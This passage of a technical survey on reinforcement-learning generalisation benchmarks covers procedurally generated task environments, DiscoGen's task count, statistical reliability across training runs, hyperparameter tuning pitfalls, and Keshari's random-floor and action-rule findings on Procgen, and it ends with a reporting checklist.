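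*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) applies the mixed design to a practical problem, heating and cooling buildings. It generates 1,000 buildings of each of six types, from single-zone houses to medium-sized offices, and divides them into training and test sets. For the commercial buildings, the generator varies size, insulation, window area and air leakage across 16 locations in North America. Four separate tests each change one thing: the goal (for example, whether the agent is penalised for using energy), the physics of the building, the equipment that the agent controls, or the type of building.

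In the physics test, Taboga and colleagues trained one agent on many houses and tested it on 100 new ones. A second agent also received four facts about each house, including its floor area and year of construction. As in the CARL experiments with specialists, they also trained a separate agent for each test house to estimate what was achievable. The specialists had the best median score by a wide margin, followed by the agent given the four facts and then the one without them. Both general agents usually kept the temperature near its target but failed badly in a few houses. The median doesn't reflect those failures, which would matter more to the people living there than the median score.

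### Generated tasks for language models

Since 2025, researchers have used the same design to train and test language models. Each instance is a puzzle or a research problem, and a program checks the answer. They can hold back whole types of task, a stricter test than holding back random seeds.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) supplies more than 100 task generators. Some parameters, such as the number of nodes in a graph, change the difficulty, while others, such as variable names, change only the presentation. The researchers trained a small model on one category of task and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy in algebra from 24% to 53% and in geometry from 1% to 23%. Training on algebra lowered its accuracy on a set of visual pattern puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

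In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 problem generators and set aside 50 for a fixed test of 2,500 problems. The more of the other generators a model trained on, the better it did on this test. They also made the implicit curriculum explicit by starting each generator with its easiest problems, such as sorting a very short list, and adding a harder level whenever the model solved at least 90% of the current hardest problems. This worked better than any fixed difficulty range they tried, because fixed ranges included too many problems that the model always or never solved.

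The most elaborate of these generators is DiscoGen. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, use it to set research problems, in which an agent has to invent part of a learning algorithm. A short configuration file states the field, which parts of the program the agent has to write, which datasets it may experiment on and which hidden datasets will test the result. For a field with $m$ replaceable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the program, the number of possible tasks is

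$$N = 6b\,(2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The factor of 6 is three possible objectives times two starting points. The first bracket is the number of ways to choose at least one part. The second is the number of ways to assign each dataset to experiments, to the test or to neither, with at least one dataset for experiments and at least one for the test. With seven parts, four datasets and one version, this gives 6 × 127 × 50 = 38,100 tasks.

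The number of parts works well as a measure of difficulty. One of the language models that Goldie and colleagues tested produced a working solution in 71% of attempts when it had to write one part, and in 41% when it had to write all of them. The researchers also had a second model repeatedly improve the agent's instructions, using 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks but always 30 rounds of revision. They then rated the resulting agents by how well their algorithms did on hidden datasets. The ratings are relative, and higher is better:

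| Tasks used to improve the instructions | Rating on new tasks in the same fields | Rating in fields held back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

More varied practice led to better results in both columns. The evidence is weaker for the held-out fields, where the uncertainty ranges for 1 and 30 tasks overlap slightly. The agents' results did not improve in this way on the datasets they could experiment with, so a test without hidden datasets would not have shown the improvement.

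### The choices that remain

Environments that combine level generators with adjustable parameters largely address the complaint that an average over seeds can't show what an agent is bad at. They also let researchers test new combinations of familiar properties, as in Leaper, with more variety than they would get from varying a few physical constants. But someone still has to choose the factors, their ranges and their weights.

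A researcher can still vary only the factors a designer thought of, and a parameter meant to control difficulty may not do so. *AutoGym* (2026), which generates tasks for tool-using language models, reports that tasks written in a single pass often have convoluted wording but are no harder to solve.

Changing one setting may also change parts of the level that the researcher meant to keep fixed. Many generators take all their random choices from a single sequence of numbers, so adding one enemy can shift every later choice and produce a different map. Comparing two levels with the same seed then doesn't isolate the effect of the setting, and the researcher has to compare averages over many levels at each setting. Using separate sequences for the map and the enemies avoids this problem.

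DiscoGen shows how much sampling weights matter. It can generate about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of them are in multi-agent reinforcement learning because that field has the most datasets. Sampling tasks uniformly would select almost nothing else, so Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing a field first and then a task within it. This is sensible, but it gives 14 fields equal weight only because DiscoGen includes them.

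For some tasks, the weights can come from real frequencies, as with Salt Lake City's intersections. The houses in Building2Building follow the statistics of Québec's housing stock, so an average over them estimates how a controller would do in Québec. The number of buildings of each type, 1,000, is not based on real frequencies, so someone who manages mostly warehouses should weight the results differently. Platform games and grid worlds have no real frequencies to match, so any set of weights for them is a convention.

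Procgen's recommended settings were arbitrary but useful because studies shared them, an advantage the more flexible environments lack. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that C-Procgen has no standard test, and that studies using different parameter values will be hard to compare.

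## Whether reported scores can be compared between agents, 2021 to 2026

Procgen scores can be hard to compare even when studies train on the same 200 levels for the same 25 million steps, as many do. A score also depends on how many times the researchers repeated the training, how they tuned the algorithm, and how the trained agent picked its actions during the test. Studies since 2021 have measured these effects, and some are larger than the usual differences between algorithms.

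### Why the generalisation gap can't rank agents

In the earlier example, agent A averages 9 on its training levels and 6 on new ones, while agent B averages 5 on both. A is the better choice for new levels of the same kind because it scores higher on them, even though its gap is 3 and B's is 0. How to interpret B's gap depends on how much an agent can score without learning anything. If random play also averages 5 on both sets of levels, B's gap is zero because B has learned nothing that raises its score. If random play averages 0, B has learned a skill that carries over completely to new levels.

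An agent can have a smaller generalisation gap and still score worse on new levels. Keshari trained two networks on BigFish, three times each. The ordinary IMPALA network averaged 2.10 on the training levels and 1.22 on new ones, a gap of 0.88. A network that combines image features at several scales averaged 6.70 and 4.42, a gap of 2.29. Ranking the two by gap would favour the ordinary network, although it scored less than a third as much on new levels. Random play averaged about 0.9 on both sets, so the ordinary network's gap was small partly because it had improved little in training. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen small gaps in games where their agents did badly on both sets.

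The gap between training and test scores can also shrink because an agent does worse on its training levels, as happened with one of the strategies that Garcin and colleagues compared. Researchers should therefore rank agents by test score and can use the gap to help explain the ranking.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

Training the same algorithm twice can produce very different agents, because the network starts from random weights and the agent explores partly at random. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to one animal. One agent's score is not enough to judge an algorithm, just as one rat's run through a maze is not enough to judge a subspecies.

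Runs of the same agent can differ greatly even on a simple task. In Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, 250 runs of DQN on CartPole fell into two groups, with about 70% averaging a return near 20 and about 30% near 250. Hardly any runs had a return near the mean of roughly 90. Someone who trained only three agents would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing only runs from the lower group.

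Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied how using only a few runs affects published comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Papers typically reported three to ten runs per game because more would take too much computation. Five runs on each of 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. The researchers chose a less demanding version of the Atari benchmark, with two to three hours of play in each of 26 games, and trained five algorithms 100 times each. They then drew small random sets from these runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported.

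The median score over the games, which is the usual summary, changed a lot from one draw to the next. A reliable median would take an estimated 50 to 100 runs. For two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, the published order may have been the wrong way round.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (2021) recommends replacing the median and mean with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all the scores. An agent can score zero in nearly half the games without lowering its median, and one enormous score can dominate the mean. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and needs fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

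They also recommend giving an interval with every summary score, calculated with the stratified bootstrap. For ten runs per game, a computer draws ten scores at random from each game's runs, allowing repeats, and calculates the summary score from them. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The method worked well from about ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow.

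Agarwal and colleagues then re-examined six algorithms on Procgen, with ten runs for each of the 16 games in the easy setting. Many papers divided each score by PPO's score in the same game before averaging. A few games then dominated the average, so the researchers advise using Procgen's fixed minimum and maximum scores instead. They also calculated how often an algorithm $X$ beats an algorithm $Y$ when one picks a game at random and compares one run of each:

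$$p_{X,Y} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_M}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of games, and $p_m$ is the probability that a run of $X$ scores higher than a run of $Y$ in game $m$, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 50% means that neither algorithm has the advantage. UCB-DrAC, which automatically chooses how to distort the training images, was claimed to improve on PLR, which chooses which levels to replay, but its probability of beating PLR was only 40% to 50%. For several other claimed improvements, the probability was 50% to 70%.

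With a figure of 60%, readers should expect the older algorithm to win quite often. The improvement may still be real, because the formula ignores the size of each win, and the new algorithm may be much better in a few games and no different in the rest.

An interval around an average also doesn't show how much individual runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one pendulum task, about 30% of the runs failed, yet the interval for the average was narrow and far from the failed runs. The range of one standard deviation around the mean also excluded them. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the runs. Someone who can train only one agent needs this range more than the interval.

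A few runs can produce similar scores by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three runs per method were too few to establish which method was best. In two tasks, the uncertainty interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to have similar scores.

### Tuning on a few seeds or on the test levels

Researchers usually choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) by trying many combinations and keeping the best, but the best of many noisy results is often partly lucky. To estimate how often this leads to a wrong conclusion, Patterson and colleagues established the true order of four algorithms on six small tasks, then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned with fewer runs. With three runs per combination, the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly 47% of the time on Acrobot (swinging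 up a two-part pendulum) and 7% on CartPole. With 30 runs, they were still wrong 22% of the time on Acrobot.

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found the same problem on Procgen. They used automatic search methods to tune IDAAC, one of the stronger Procgen algorithms, on five random seeds, then trained it with the chosen settings on ten new ones. These seeds control the randomness of a training run and are unrelated to the numbers that identify levels. On BigFish, the settings chosen by the search method PB2 scored 26.1 on the tuning seeds and 3.4 on the new ones, compared with 6.8 for IDAAC's published settings. A paper that reported the tuning seeds would have claimed almost four times the baseline's score for settings that scored about half the baseline on new seeds.

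Each score came from only ten episodes, which probably made lucky results more common. Tuning on more seeds did not reliably solve the problem. On Acrobot, it helped a simple random search, but two methods that were more elaborate did worse.

Scores also depend on how much each method was tuned. IDAAC's creators used 810 training runs to choose its settings, whereas Eimer and colleagues allowed their search methods 16 or 64. If a paper tunes its own method thoroughly but runs the baseline with default settings, part of the difference in scores comes from the tuning. In the 2020 Procgen competition, better tuning and a larger network more than doubled the baseline algorithm's score.

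IDAAC's published settings also differ from game to game, so its score reflects separate tuning for each game. Scoring well with one setting for all games is harder. When Patterson and colleagues required a single setting across their six tasks, a DQN-type agent that had looked reliable did worse than random play in two of them.

A researcher who chooses settings by their test scores has a further advantage over one who doesn't. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), a study of machine learning in general, found significant overfitting from this practice on every benchmark tested. In *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022), a new model for agents that act in simulated surroundings beat the best existing models on one set of unseen environments and lost to them on another. The researchers suspect they had fitted their design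 to the first set without noticing.

Tuning an agent's settings on Procgen's test scores is unlikely to favour particular test levels, because the generator can produce fresh levels for every test. But the tuned settings still benefit from information from far more than 200 levels, which gives the agent an advantage over a competitor tuned only on the training levels.

The remedy is a third set of contexts that the researcher uses only to choose settings. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* has separate training, validation and test environments with different physics. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that improve control policies on their own, uses 16 hidden cases per environment to select a policy and another 32 to score it. On Procgen a third set is easy to create, because seeds are practically unlimited.

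### The random floor and the choice of actions

Keshari recommends reporting the random floor with every generalisation gap. The random floor is the average return of a policy that picks actions at random, measured on the same levels and with the same test code as the agent. Procgen's normalisation already subtracts the score of an agent that can't see the screen, but it uses one fixed number per game. Keshari measures the floor separately on the training and test levels, so each of the agent's scores can be compared with the floor for the same levels. In Heist, random play averaged 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the test levels. This gap of 0.39 arose without any learning, though a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

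The study covers eight Procgen games in the easy setting. For each game, Keshari trained six PPO agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number. Three agents had the IMPALA network and three the multi-scale one. Each agent then played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on 100 other levels.

A PPO policy gives each of Procgen's 15 actions a probability. In a test, the agent can draw its action according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, or it can always take the most probable action. Keshari tested every agent both ways. The table shows average returns over the six agents:

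| Game | Random floor, test levels | Sampled, training levels | Sampled, test levels | Gap when sampling | Most probable action, test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 4.40 | 2.82 | 1.58 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 0.60 |
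| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 0.45 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, 1.55 and 1.54, but the gaps mean different things. In Miner, the agents scored five times as much as random play on new levels, so they had learned a skill and lost part of it. In Heist, they scored slightly less than random play, and the difference was not statistically significant. Heist gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so the agents completed about 29% of the new levels and random play completed about 32%. Even on the training levels, the agents' score of 4.42 was not significantly above random play's 3.54.

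StarPilot and CoinRun both have a gap close to zero. In StarPilot, the agents scored eleven times as much as random play, so their skill carried over well. In CoinRun, they also beat random play, but their 5.72 was only slightly above the 5 that an agent scores without seeing the screen. In Dodgeball, they beat random play but scored below the blind agent's 1.5. Keshari acknowledges that a blind agent, or one that repeats the best single action, would be a stricter baseline than random play.

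Keshari counts the BigFish result as unresolved, although the average test score of 2.82 is more than three times the floor. That average combines three IMPALA agents that averaged 1.22 with three multi-scale agents that averaged 4.42, so it does not show how either network performed. The significance test also has to be stricter when it covers eight games, because one of eight comparisons is more likely to look convincing by luck. BossFight is unresolved for the same reasons.

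The last column shows the largest effect in the study. In Miner, the same networks on the same levels scored 5.93 when they sampled their actions and 0.60 when they took the most probable ones. All six agents scored above the random floor when sampling and below it when taking the most probable action. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action scored higher, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one rule to the other.

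The rule for choosing actions can also affect which agent ranks first. In Miner, the multi-scale network scored 6.26 to IMPALA's 5.60 when the agents sampled their actions, but 0.50 to IMPALA's 0.70 when they took the most probable ones. Three runs per network are too few to trust either difference, but two papers that used different rules could have reported opposite winners.

### Why the most probable action can be worse than chance

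Suppose an agent stands to the right of a wall and gives "left" a probability of 30% and "up" 25%. If it always takes the most probable action, it will push against the wall until time runs out, but if it samples from these probabilities, it will soon move up. Keshari considers this kind of repetition a plausible reason for the low scores. In the clothing experiment of Ghosh and colleagues, an agent similarly kept repeating the same wrong answer.

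Another possible reason is that several Procgen actions do the same thing. In Miner, three of the 15 actions move the player left. If each has a probability of 15%, the total probability of moving left is 45%, but "up" at 25% would still be the most probable single action. Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The scores didn't improve significantly in any game, and in Miner and Heist they stayed below the floor. Repetition is therefore the more likely explanation, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

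Taking the most probable action can also narrow the gap while the agent gets worse. In Heist, it reduced the gap from 1.54 to 0.71, but the two scores were then 1.16 and 0.45, both far below random play.

Equivalent actions also complicate the use of entropy as a check on training, which is common. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and a high value may suggest that the agent hasn't finished learning. By Keshari's thresholds, the policies were doubtful in six of the eight games, but the agents in four of those six scored clearly above the random floor. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects. Comparing the agent's score with the random floor is a more direct check.

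### Longer training in Heist

Keshari trained agents for 25 million steps on three of the games. The Heist scores mentioned earlier, 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on new ones, come from these longer runs. After 8 million steps they were 4.42 and 2.88, so almost all of the improvement was on the training levels, and the agents still did no better than random play on new ones. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only reason the gap between the two scores grew from 1.54 to 3.94. Cobbe and colleagues' own PPO agents ended near 2 on new Heist levels, which suggests that the failure isn't specific to Keshari's setup.

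After the longer training, the gap in Heist was 4.47 for IMPALA and 3.41 for the multi-scale network, a statistically significant difference. This does not establish that the multi-scale network generalises better, because neither network's test score (about 2.7 for IMPALA and 3.3 for the multi-scale network) was clearly different from random play. About a third of the difference in gaps came from IMPALA's higher score on the training levels.

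### What twelve codebases do

Keshari examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to find out which rule published studies use. Eleven test on new levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO or similar methods, so those projects at least share a rule. In nine of the eleven, though, the test code inherits the rule from another part of the program, so the researchers may never have considered the choice.

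Other studies have the agent take its most probable action. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* does this on its 200 training levels, so its scores differ from the usual ones in both the levels used and the rule for choosing actions. DQN-type algorithms normally take the action with the highest estimated value, because that is the policy they learn. Comparing such an agent with a PPO agent that samples its actions can be fair, since each follows the policy it learned.

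Six of the eleven projects also report a running average of test episodes played during training. The average covers several versions of the policy, so it isn't the score of any single agent. Reporting the best result during training is worse. The published score for CURL, an Atari algorithm, was the highest of ten such results. CURL was claimed to be better than the older algorithm DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, its score was far above CURL's published score.

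Keshari's audit covers code, and the projects may have used other programs to produce their published scores, so it doesn't show that any particular score is wrong.

### Which levels the agent happens to get

Procgen draws different test levels each time unless the researcher sets a seed for the test. Keshari compared two networks by testing the same Heist agents on three random draws of levels, and the p-value for the difference in test scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a paper could have reported a significant difference or none, depending on the draw.

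A rough calculation shows why. Each Heist episode earns 0 or 10, and the agents succeed about 30% of the time. With 128 episodes, the standard error of the average is

$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{128}} \approx 0.4$$

The two networks differed by only about 0.7. Combining the three draws gives 384 episodes and reduces the standard error to about 0.23. Papers also choose their test levels differently. Chen and colleagues test on an unlimited stream of levels starting at number 200, while Keshari uses 100 levels starting at number 1,000. Both samples come from the same generator, so their averages should agree over enough levels, but an average over 100 levels can still vary somewhat by chance.

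Keshari's study is small, covering half of Procgen's games and one algorithm, with three runs per network for most results. Keshari also chose the statistical tests after seeing a first set of results. At 8 million steps the agents were weak, with an average normalised test score of 0.19, and training omitted the usual reward rescaling. Agents that train longer often become more certain of their actions, which should make the choice of rule less important. In StarPilot, where policies were most certain, the two rules already gave similar scores. The tenfold difference in Miner may therefore be much smaller for fully trained agents. These limitations do not weaken the case for measuring the floor, which takes minutes.

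### What a report has to state

Agarwal and colleagues, Eimer and colleagues, and Keshari each give recommendations for reporting. Together they imply that two agents are comparable only if readers know the following about both:

1. **The contexts.** For Procgen, these are the difficulty setting, the training and test levels, and the seed for drawing the test levels.
2. **The training runs.** The report should give the number of steps and independent runs, with an interval for the average and preferably the score of every run.
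3. **The policy in the test.** It should be one fixed version, and the action rule should be the same on training and test levels.
4. **The tuning.** Readers need to know which levels and seeds the researchers used to choose the settings, how many training runs this took, and whether the baseline had the same budget.
5. **The scores behind the gap.** The training score, the test score and the random floor on both sets should appear for each game.
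6. **The statistical tests.** Researchers should choose them before seeing the results and correct for the number of comparisons.

If the trained networks are available, anyone can quickly correct for differences between two reports in the action rule or the test levels by repeating the test. Correcting for unequal tuning takes much more computation because it requires new training runs.

The points about training runs, tuning and statistical tests apply unchanged to tests with named parameters such as gravity or pole length. The point about the action rule also applies if the algorithm learns probabilities for its actions. The contexts are easier to report, because a researcher can state the ranges and list the exact values. A test on a fixed grid of pole lengths needs no seed for choosing contexts, because they are not drawn at random.

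The random floor can matter even more when agents are tested outside the trained range of a parameter. On Procgen, training and test levels come from the same generator, so random play scores about the same on both. Outside the trained range, the task may be harder and random play may score less. A researcher can measure the floor at each value of the parameter, and can train specialists to estimate the best achievable return, as in the optimality gap. If an agent's return falls by 30 outside the trained range and the best achievable return also falls by 30, the drop is not evidence that the agent failed to generalise.
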